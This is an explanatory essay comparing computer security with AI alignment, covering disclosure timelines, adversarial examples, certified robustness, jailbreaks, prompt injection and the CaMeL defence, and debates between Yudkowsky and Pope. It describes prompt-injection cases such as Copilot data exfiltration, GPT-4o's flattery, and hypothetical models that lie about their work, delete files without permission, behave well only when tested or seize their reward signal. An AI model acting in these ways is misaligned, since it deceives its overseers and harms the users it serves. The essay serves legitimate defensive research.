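Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes the flaws it finds. Starting with reports made in January 2027, the period falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, and AI has made that assumption less reliable. A volunteer with too many reports to read may miss the shorter deadline. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with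 maintainers and supply a patch where possible.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers see attackers getting better at using AI to do this.

### Lists for AI systems

MITRE's ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK for AI, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and gives case studies. NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts such attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. They include poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read.

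The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that outside testers report AI flaws on a standard form and receive legal protection if they act in good faith. A central body would pass each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw.

| Resource | Does it cover attacks on AI? | Does it cover misaligned behaviour? |
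|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | No |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if the harm becomes public | Yes, if the harm becomes public |
| Longpre and colleagues' flaw reports | Yes | Yes, if an outside tester finds it |

The 2026 cases in which AI models entered real companies' systems during tests would fit the incident database. But if a developer catches a model lying about its work during training and fixes the problem before release, none of these resources is likely to record it. Other developers could learn from such a case, which is a good argument for the open database of misalignments that Reis and La Cava propose.

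### Threat models for alignment

At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the risks of AI into four areas, according to which actor, if any, has bad intent:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
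- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. The areas can also be harder to apply than STRIDE. An engineer can classify a changed price as tampering without knowing anything about the culprit's mind. But suppose an AI agent that runs a power grid burns out a line that was due for maintenance. This is a mistake if the agent didn't know about the maintenance and misalignment if it did, and nobody can reliably check what a model knows. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include biases the model has learned as a kind of instinct, which puts more cases under misalignment but doesn't make the check any easier.

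The four areas identify the adversary but not what it can see and do. In 2022 the alignment researcher Beren Millidge complained that alignment proposals often leave this vague. Some authors tacitly assume a system much like current ones, while others assume a superintelligence that knows almost everything. He suggested a rough scale with four levels:

1. A scaled-up version of current systems, with limited planning ability.
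2. A more advanced system that can also write and run any program it needs.
3. A superintelligence that still cannot solve problems beyond the known limits of computation.
4. A hypothetical system with unlimited computing power.

Millidge argued that protection involves trade-offs. Most people don't secure their email against a national spy agency, and researchers who reject every method that would fail at level 4 may discard one that works on the systems they will actually have. The scale would let them state the highest level at which they expect a method to work.

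It is less clear how to tell which level a system has reached. AI agents already write and run programs, which Millidge placed at level 2, but they may not have the other abilities he expected at that level. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by stating specific powers instead of a level, so that critics know which assumptions to attack. For the email agent discussed earlier, they might assume that the model can read every message and write any text, but cannot change the program that checks its actions or pass notes to other copies of itself.

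### Could an alignment failure have a CVE number?

Some failures of AI systems are already in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's assistant Copilot send out private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers. The threat came from an attacker, and Microsoft could change the software around the model.

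A failure with no attacker is harder to describe in such a list. For example, in April 2025 an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The failure could be tied to a specific version of the model, and returning to the previous version served as a patch, but the failure had no location that a programmer could point to. OpenAI thought that several changes to the training had probably combined to cause it, although each had looked beneficial by itself. The previous version also flattered users at times, so the patch reduced the problem without removing it.

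Other AI failures may lack even a clear version or patch. A developer can change a hosted model without telling users, and can't recall a model that people have downloaded. A failure report would therefore need to include the date, the model's instructions and tools, and how often the behaviour occurred.

How often a failure occurs matters because a model may behave differently on each run. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in one run out of 1,000, and the developer retrains it. A tester who then sees no deletions in 100 runs has learned little, because even the old model would pass that test about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The old model would pass a 3,000-run test about 5 percent of the time.

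Alignment researchers may therefore get more use from an equivalent of CWE, which lists types of mistake without needing a location or patch for each one. Testers can check any new model for problems such as flattering users or exceeding permissions. Such a list would help less with prevention than CWE does, because programmers can prevent out-of-bounds reads by checking lengths, but nobody has an equally reliable way to prevent flattery.

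Some of the exact tests would have to stay secret so that developers could not train models just to pass them. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from fully checking the results.

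## Is computer security a science?

Shared lists of flaws don't show whether the measures experts recommend make anyone safer. In 2010 the US Department of Defense complained that it was hard to tell whether a change to its networks made them more secure or less. It asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, whether cybersecurity could become a science. The National Security Agency had already helped sponsor a workshop on the question, and it later began awarding a yearly prize for the best "science of security" paper. Dan Geer, one of the judges, wrote that the judges' views of what that phrase meant varied "rather a lot".

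### Laws about attacks and defences

Defenders have the resources to prepare only for attacks they know about, so new kinds of attack tend to succeed. In *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity*, Schneider (2011) wanted developers to build systems from first principles instead, using laws that state which class of defences enforces which class of policies against which class of attacks. He thought cryptography came close to being such a science, although it supplies only one of the building blocks of a secure system.

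Under one of his own laws, reference monitors can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run of a program. A monitor can enforce "send nothing after reading the payroll file", because it can stop the program just before the first message. It cannot exactly enforce "reveal nothing about the payroll". Suppose the program prints the number 7. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the program would have printed if the payroll had been different, and the monitor can observe only one run. Designers can use the stricter first policy instead, but it also blocks harmless messages.

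JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) concluded that the field had no "laws of nature" like those of physics, because people built the world it studies and attackers keep changing their methods. For example, early Unix passwords had about 2⁵³ possibilities, which once seemed enough. By 2010 a single processor core could test about 2²⁵ of them a second, so 1,000 cores could try them all in about three days.

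These views conflict less than they seem. Schneider's law is a theorem, so faster computers cannot make it false, and JASON also recommended cryptography and other mathematical methods. But a few theorems are far from a complete science. In 2011 a federal research plan set the goal of developing a body of laws for real-world settings within ten years, and engineers still have no such body of laws.

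JASON was more worried about experiments. Researchers had no accepted way to report them so that others could repeat the work, and they could publish without showing that the results were reproducible. JASON recommended shared protocols and expert reviews of the evidence, like the Cochrane Library's reviews in medicine. JASON still declared that "There is a science of cyber-security".

Schneider also wanted experiments to test the assumptions behind his laws. A standard way to keep a service correct is to run 2t + 1 copies of it and take the majority answer, which works if at most t copies fail. With seven copies, up to three can fail. The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't predict how many copies will fail. Faults in separate machines are usually unrelated, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy can use it against all seven because they run the same code. Schneider cites an experiment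 in which even versions written by independent teams shared flaws.

### What a proof leaves open

Herley and van Oorschot think security researchers often confuse deductive claims, which follow with certainty from definitions and assumptions, with empirical claims, which depend on observation and could always turn out to be wrong. Euclid's theorems are certain, for example, but only measurement can show whether physical space fits his axioms. Likewise, a security proof is about a mathematical system, and whether a running computer fits that system is an empirical question.

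Deduction alone cannot establish even that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is true by definition, even when the attacker steals the key. It becomes a claim about the world only with an added assumption, for example that attackers guess keys and can make 2⁶⁴ guesses but not 2¹²⁸.

Herley and van Oorschot therefore object to Schneider's definition of science, which covers any laws that predict accurately, including those reached by deduction. Their objection is slightly unfair to Schneider, who said that experiments must test the axioms. It applies better to the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, who argued that no measurement can show that attacks on a design are infeasible, so only a formal model can. Herley and van Oorschot reply that a formal model can't show this about a real system either.

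Like Koblitz and Menezes, they find the phrase "provable security" misleading, but they value proofs for narrowing doubt to a few assumptions. After reports that the National Security Agency could read some encrypted traffic, David Adrian and colleagues looked for a weakness in how people used Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Because the method depends on few assumptions, they had few possible weaknesses to check. They found that many servers shared the same few primes, so an agency that did one huge calculation for a prime could then read many connections with little further computation.

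Herley and van Oorschot also reviewed work labelled "Science of Security" and did not find that it followed scientific principles any better than other security research. Their review was selective and they did not score the papers, so their finding is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. They also cite a workshop whose experience suggests that researchers' habits are hard to change. Its organisers spent three years trying to make authors state their hypotheses explicitly, with almost no success, because enforcing the rule would have left them with no papers.

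### Password rules that no evidence could refute

In 2016 Herley argued that many common security claims can never be shown false. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may succeed later. Nobody can therefore refute the claim "you must do X to be secure", since that would require showing that some system is secure without doing X.

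Under one rule, a secure password needs at least eight characters, including letters, digits and special characters. A password of twelve random lower-case letters breaks this rule. If nobody guesses it for ten years, a defender of the rule can still say that somebody may guess it next year.

One could instead define a secure password as one that withstands 10¹⁴ guesses. There are 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, strings of twelve lower-case letters, so an attacker making that many guesses would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of finding a random one. "Password1!" obeys the rule, but an attacker would guess it almost at once. The rule is therefore wrong under this definition. But a defender of the rule can still say that real attackers may manage more than 10¹⁴ guesses, and no observation can rule that out.

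The rule goes back to Robert Morris and Ken Thompson, who found in the 1970s that users chose English words as passwords. They recommended mixing in other characters, reasonably assuming that users would then choose something closer to a random string. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to check whether the first recommendation worked. About three decades later, studies of real passwords, including Joseph Bonneau's analysis of data from 70 million Yahoo users, showed that mixing in other characters did not work as expected. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter also found that when organisations made users change their passwords, many of the new ones were easy to guess from the old.

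Herley and van Oorschot conclude that such rules pile up because people can always argue for adding one but cannot show that one is unnecessary. They prefer claims about outcomes that could turn out to be false, such as "criminals will take over fewer accounts next year if passwords follow the rule."

In practice, evidence can still lead people to drop a rule that is impossible to refute. It took almost forty years, but in 2017 NIST advised against both character rules and routine password changes. The studies had not shown that any password was secure without these rules, but they had undermined the reasons for having them.

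### Five complaints and a reply

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, argued that security already is a science. They blame the contrary view on logical empiricism, a school of philosophy that treated science as a set of logical statements to test against observation. Philosophers had largely abandoned it by 1970. They answer five common complaints:

| Complaint | Reply |
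|---|---|
| Experiments are impossible or unethical | Careful observation is enough. Astronomers don't set off supernovae |
| Nobody can reproduce the results | Reproduction takes many forms, and other sciences rarely manage all of them |
| There are no laws of nature | Biologists explain how mechanisms work without relying on universal laws |
| There is no common language | Theoretical and experimental physicists use different jargon and translate |
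| It is just engineering | Science and engineering depend on each other |

Studies of passwords show that security research can be useful without discovering laws of nature. One study of 49 students found that they often reused passwords, and an analysis of hundreds of thousands of leaked passwords later confirmed the pattern. Serge Egelman and colleagues tested a meter that shows users how strong a password is. People chose stronger passwords with the meter in the laboratory, but it made no detectable difference in a field study with a less important account. A company deciding whether to add a meter can learn from both results.

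Spring and his co-authors also criticise Herley and van Oorschot for relying on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be refutable by observation. They particularly object to the statement that refuting evidence is definitive. They have a point, because if testers break into a network with a new firewall, the firewall may be useless, or someone may have set it up badly. Herley and van Oorschot acknowledge this difficulty in an appendix.

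The password rule is still unjustified under a better philosophy of science. Spring and colleagues also want general claims to rest on proper evidence, and the rule had very little. The two groups agree on much of the practical advice, including that researchers should state their assumptions and stop envying physics and cryptography. Spring and colleagues would rather ask why a scientific process produces unsatisfactory results than whether it counts as science.

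### How security researchers work

In 2016, Jeffrey Carver and colleagues examined the papers from a leading 2015 security conference. The papers were generally easy to read, but they often left out the research objectives, how the researchers had chosen their cases, and what might make the results invalid.

In 2022 Daniel Arp and colleagues looked for ten common mistakes in 30 prominent papers that applied machine learning to security problems. Every paper had at least three. One of these mistakes is ignoring how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If 100 files in a million are malicious, it raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so it would be almost useless in practice despite its high score.

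Some conferences now have committees that check whether authors' code works. Daniel Olszewski and colleagues studied nearly 750 papers on machine learning and security from 2013 to 2022. They found no significant change in how often authors shared code and data after the committees began, but code that had passed a check was more likely to run.

These findings support JASON's complaint about experiments, at least for the kinds of paper the researchers examined. They also give some support to Spring and colleagues, because security researchers are measuring their own errors and testing remedies.

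### Does an intelligent adversary make security special?

Geer thought cybersecurity might differ from every other field because it has "sentient opponents". Attackers respond to better defenses with new kinds of attack, whereas building a better bridge doesn't cause new kinds of storm. Herley and van Oorschot reply that biological and military systems also have to survive adversaries, and that no accepted definition of science excludes fields that have them.

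The comparison with biology is limited. JASON noted that biological viruses evolve but do not plan, whereas a malware author can buy the common antivirus programs and adjust the malware until none of them detects it. In 2010, online services would run this test for a fee. Armies face opponents who plan, but Herley and van Oorschot mention them only briefly and don't show that military research produces lasting predictions.

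Security can be studied scientifically despite adversaries, but they limit how long some results stay true. A filter that blocks 99 percent of last year's attacks may block fewer of this year's if attackers have changed their methods. Spring and colleagues accept that active adversaries, secrecy and changing software make it harder to build general knowledge about security.

Schneider suggested comparing defences with each other instead of counting the attacks each one stops. He and Riccardo Pucella compared two defences for programs in a language like C. One is strong type checking, which stops a program from misusing its data. The other secretly rearranges each copy of a program so that attackers can't rely on its layout. They proved how the attacks stopped by one defence relate to those stopped by the other. The result covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided real programs behave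 like those in the model.

### Sorting claims about alignment

The theorems about debate and undetectable backdoors are deductive, so no experiment can refute them, but experiments can show that their assumptions don't hold for the models developers train. Schneider's law about monitors also applies to AI agents. A monitor can stop an email agent from writing to strangers, but it cannot exactly enforce "reveal nothing about the user's passwords".

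Some claims about AI alignment are empirical, such as "this model deletes files without permission in fewer than one run in 1,000" and "ordinary training produces debaters good enough for the theorem to apply". Tests could show that either is false, but favourable results would support them only for similar models and conditions.

The claim "Developers must understand a model's inner workings for it to be safe" has the same form as the password rule. If a model that nobody understood behaved well for ten years, a defender of the claim could still say that it was waiting to misbehave. No test could refute the claim that a model hides a bad goal too well for tests to find, either. Both claims could still be true even though they can't be refuted.

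Researchers can replace such claims with ones that an experiment could disprove. For instance, they could train twenty models, give ten of them a hidden goal, and ask two groups of auditors to identify those ten. If the group that could inspect the models' internal activity did no better than the group that could only talk to the models, that would count against the value of understanding a model's inner workings. The test would be weaker evidence about goals that arise by accident, which may be harder to find than planted ones.

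Some alignment rules will still have to rest on argument, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to test them. Developers who adopt such a rule should record the assumption behind it, so that others can test the assumption and, if they find it false, drop the rule.

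## What happened when security methods were applied to trained models?

The longest trial of security methods on trained models has involved image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. Researchers have been attacking and defending them for more than a decade. In 2013 two groups described how to alter a picture so slightly that people would see no difference but a classifier would mislabel it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

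Unlike "harmless", robustness to such changes has a precise definition. Suppose x is a picture whose correct label is y. A classifier f is robust at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one of the picture's colour values. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, ε is usually 8/255. An attacker may then raise or lower each value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker usually knows everything about the classifier, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but here the defender has no key to keep secret.

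To find an adversarial example, an attacker calculates the gradient, which shows whether raising each colour value slightly would make the correct label more or less likely. The attacker moves every value a little in the direction that makes the correct label less likely, then recalculates and repeats. Small changes add up because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If a classifier's score were a simple sum in which each value had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, moving every value by 0.03 could lower the score by about 0.92. Real networks are more complicated, and researchers still don't fully understand why they are so vulnerable.

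### Defences published and broken

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine unproved defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. All nine were meant to resist an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Some of these first cleaned up the picture with a step that has no gradient. Since cleaning hardly changes the picture, the attacker can run the whole defence but calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. This and similar methods broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Four of the seven, used on their own, had 0 percent accuracy under attack.

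By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence also tested it against attacks designed for it, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose to study, using only existing techniques. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken someone else's, without adapting it to their own.

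Early cipher designers made a similar mistake when they counted possible keys, which measures the difficulty of only one kind of attack. But cryptographers escaped the cycle partly by finding good definitions. Researchers on adversarial examples had a precise definition almost from the start, but they had no way to build an accurate classifier and prove that it met the definition, as cryptographers use reductions to prove for ciphers.

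Adversarial training, one of the nine defences from 2018, held up fairly well. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way was right 47 percent of the time.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests such models with a standard set of attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 of its entries. These are the most robust models for two sets of pictures:

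| Pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, with 1,000 categories (ε = 4/255) | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91% |

Defences have improved since 2018, but the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures when attacked, a failure rate that would make a cipher useless. The newest entry dates from 2024, so later defences may do better.

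A perfect score may be impossible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted that adding computing power and data would raise CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack to only about 90 percent. From a small test, they estimated that people would also level off near 90 percent. This is because some altered pictures no longer show what their labels say, so even this precise definition counts some sensible answers as errors.

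### A guarantee from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds against every attack within a stated limit. Their method turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

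Suppose f gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability p, which is above ½. Then g keeps that label for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve to its left. The size of a change is now the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

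The proof works because changing the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and his co-authors worked out the worst classifier consistent with the known value of p. Even for that classifier, the top label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) after a change of size d. In the example, that probability is at least 75 percent after a change of 0.3. The bound doesn't fall to 50 percent, where another label could win, until the change reaches 0.64.

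Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and his co-authors estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. They accepted a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. Each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the cost of certifying 50,000 of them at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The results depend heavily on the radius:

| Radius | Pictures with a correct, certified label | Correct labels on unaltered pictures |
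|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Like Shannon's proof for the one-time pad, it needs no hardness assumption, but the radius is small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by the 4 steps that RobustBench allows gives a distance of about 6.1, almost ten times the 0.64 in the example. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people can't see.

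The proof also doesn't cover other kinds of change, such as turning the picture on its side, if they exceed the radius. It doesn't show that the label is right either, since a classifier that called every picture a cat would be perfectly robust by this measure.

### Why nobody can simply check the network

An exact check of the network would avoid both the noise and the sampling. Many networks consist of units that add up their inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. A program that checks every possible input may have to consider both cases for each unit, or up to 2ⁿ combinations for n units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete.

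An NP-complete problem can still be easy in particular cases, as the knapsack system showed, and here that helps the defender. Katz and his co-authors verified several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but their program could skip most of them. It proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict when the other aircraft was far enough away. According to Cohen and his co-authors, exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units by 2019.

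Developers can make the task easier by building in a limit on how much a network's output can change when its input does. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended this approach to models with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its certificates don't require random sampling, but they still cover only small changes to a picture.

Software engineers rely on the structure that designers give a program. The team that verified seL4 could divide it into functions with stated purposes, and a programmer could fix Heartbleed by adding a length check in one place. The code that runs a neural network is also readable, but it mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and nobody chose each of them for a stated purpose, so there is no design to check them against and no faulty line to correct. Katz and his co-authors called the structure of large networks "incomprehensible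 to humans".

### Language models remove the limits

In research on image classifiers, the attacker may make only small changes to the image, and anyone can check whether the label is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that neither is true for language models. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Success is also harder to check because "harmful" has no formal definition.

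Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and a defence that filters answers in much the same way can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. Automatic search for attacks also works less well on text than on pictures, because words don't change in tiny steps. The strongest attacks often come from people, so developers mostly train their models against attacks that somebody has already found.

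Attackers can still get most language models to produce content that the safeguards are meant to block. Newer models are harder to attack, but Rando and colleagues think developers have reduced the average failure rate much more than the success rate of the best attacks. They recommend working on narrow, exactly defined problems, because researchers who can't solve those are unlikely to solve vaguer ones. That advice is sound for measuring progress, but companies need to protect the models people already use before the results are in.

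### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

An agent that reads strangers' text is open to prompt injection, in which the text contains instructions meant for the agent. Hidden instructions were used this way against Microsoft's Copilot. Similarly, if a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, an applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application.

Programmers have solved a similar problem, SQL injection, which is the flaw in the payment form's name field. They send the database the command and the customer's text separately, so it never treats the text as a command.

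A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any third-party text all become one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but neither method is guaranteed to work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He called the model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting "confused deputy", an old term for a program tricked into misusing its powers.

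He advised engineers to assume that an attacker may control the model and to use ordinary software to limit what it can do. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This is almost the reverse of the Bell-LaPadula rules, which stop secrets from flowing down to people without clearance, because it is meant to stop a stranger's instructions from flowing up to powerful tools. It is just as strict, since an agent that had read one stranger's email could no longer open the user's calendar.

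### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies access rules more selectively. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to the client named in the notes:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the client's address and send the minutes there.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address.
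3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks it against a rule, such as "send minutes only to people in the user's contacts".

A stranger who has edited the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the model that wrote the program never saw the notes. But the stranger can still supply a false address, so the system needs the rule.

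Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, and processed nearly three times as much text. These are modest drawbacks for an agent with access to a bank account, but may be too great for one that only looks up train times.

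*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design can protect a company that has no access to a model's internals. It criticises writing the programs in a form of Python, because features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. Someone also has to write the rules, and the rules don't protect the content of an answer. A hidden line in a CV could still raise the applicant's score, since the CV is supposed to affect the score.

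### Outside the model and inside it

Randomised smoothing and CaMeL both provide guarantees that hold whatever the model has learned, because the guarantees come from a calculation or an ordinary program around the model. This is why old security ideas such as limited privileges and labels on data carried over well.

Defences inside the model have mostly failed when they relied on the model to recognise an attack or respond correctly to inputs nobody had tried. Adversarial training is a partial exception. *LipNeXt* is a clearer one because it uses a network designed to be analysed. Both depend on a narrow definition of a small change to the input, and nobody has a comparable definition of harmful advice.

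### Six parallels with computer security

Williams-King and colleagues compare the safety training of language models with six problems in computer security. Their best-supported comparison is between prompt injection and memory corruption, in which an attacker's input changes a program's memory. Both attacks exploit systems that mix data with instructions. Programmers can avoid most memory errors by switching to a language such as Rust, but no language model offers similar protection against prompt injection. The CaMeL defense partly separates instructions from data by keeping one model away from untrusted text.

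Researchers have compared the search for ways around a model's safeguards to the search for zero-day exploits, attacks that defenders have never seen. In both cases, finding an attack usually takes less work than building a defence. But a flaw in a model can be harder to remove than a flaw in software, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

They argue that safety training resembles the security added to internet routing, because both came after the original design. They propose designing for safety from the start, but the internet's history also supports adding a protective layer on top. Routing is still insecure, but people can bank online because TLS encrypts their traffic. A protective layer may be the best available option for models whose inner workings nobody knows how to design.

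The weakest comparison is between routing and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. A dishonest network operator can attract traffic by announcing false routes. Digital signatures make such announcements harder to forge, but they can't show that a reward measures what the developers wanted.

Some malware does nothing harmful when it detects an analyst's virtual machine, and some Russian ransomware does nothing on a computer with a Cyrillic keyboard. A deceptive model could similarly behave well when it detects a test. Analysts can take malware apart to look for the instruction that makes this check, but a trained model may contain no readable instruction to find.

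Williams-King and his co-authors argue that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods. They cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and reduced its errors to about four, or 0.01 per 1,000 lines. Ordinary software of that size would have 6,000 to 20,000. The example supports careful engineering more than formal proof, because NASA's programmers relied mainly on detailed specifications and repeated reviews. The programmers also knew what each part of the program was for. Developers can hold the software around a model to that standard, but not yet the model itself.

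## Does alignment face an adversary, and can it learn from being broken?

Defences such as CaMeL protect a model from outsiders who want it to misbehave. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI developers need a security engineer's habits even when no outsider is involved. He argues that a strong optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest on its goal, strains a design much as an attacker does.

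### Yudkowsky's argument

*AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment problems, starts from the claim that strong optimisers find openings their designers didn't foresee. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, maximises a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would train the agent by controlling this signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of it. AIXI would still be working as defined, because its only goal is to maximise reward.

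Predicting what an optimiser will do therefore means claiming that nothing else it could do would score higher. Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Both help with compression, but the prediction fails if anything helps more. A device that encrypts an endless string of zeros and then reveals the key helps far more, because the data look random until the key makes them compressible to almost nothing.

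Yudkowsky contrasts two kinds of task. A bridge builder needs to show that

there is a design d such that d works.

A security engineer needs to show that

there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d withstands a.

A security engineer can't stop after finding one good design, as a bridge builder can, because a design that has survived a thousand attacks may still fail against the next one. Yudkowsky says alignment has the same problem, except that the design must withstand every plan the optimiser might find. He adds that people are bad at finding flaws in their own work. An amateur who invents a cipher, for example, tends to imagine the enemy looking at the scrambled text and giving up. Researchers should therefore presume that any new alignment scheme fails until it has survived a sustained attack.

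His final step has no close counterpart in computer security. People can't expect to contain an opponent far cleverer than they are, so the first line of defence must be an AI that doesn't want to harm them. Arbital proposes asking whether a system would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its designers have built the wrong system, even if it is too weak to hurt anyone now.

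An anonymous commenter on the page objected that the argument combines two different problems. In one, people optimise a system for X and regret getting X, as with AIXI. In the other, they optimise for X and get a system that pursues Y, which happened to correlate with X during training. The commenter agreed that the second problem is real but saw no defence of the claim that it resembles facing an attacker. Another commenter replied that a capable system pursuing Y might pretend to pursue X.

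### Pope's objections

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent, argued that computer security is a poor guide to how hard alignment is because training is not an adversary. Attackers study a defence to find a way around it, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, would not do this to a method that gives models good values. Because attackers adapt, a defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, whereas Pope considered an alignment method that works 99 percent of the time very close to a full solution.

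He also noted that trained models tolerate changes that would ruin a cryptosystem. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss in performance. They can train a model separately on two tasks, add the two sets of changes together, and get a model that is good at both. But swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole. For example, websites add random characters to each password before scrambling it for storage, so that a thief can't look up the scrambled password in a ready-made table. Adding the characters after the scrambling would be nearly useless.

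This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody chose those changes to do harm. Image classifiers also stay accurate when a little random noise is added, but a chosen change of the same size can make them misclassify an image.

Pope accepted that users attack models, but replied that the models don't attack themselves and that it is unreasonable to expect perfect resistance. Enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but people can still be good if they try to avoid such situations. Pope thought developers could train an AI to do the same.

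### What a 1 percent flaw rate means

Suppose a system fails in 1 percent of uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The owners of an email assistant could live with that, but not the operators of a system whose first failure would be fatal.

Someone searching for flaws changes the calculation much more. If a flaw affects only one situation in a million, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in 100 random uses. But a searcher who can try ten million situations on a copy of the system will almost certainly find the flaw, and can then trigger it every time.

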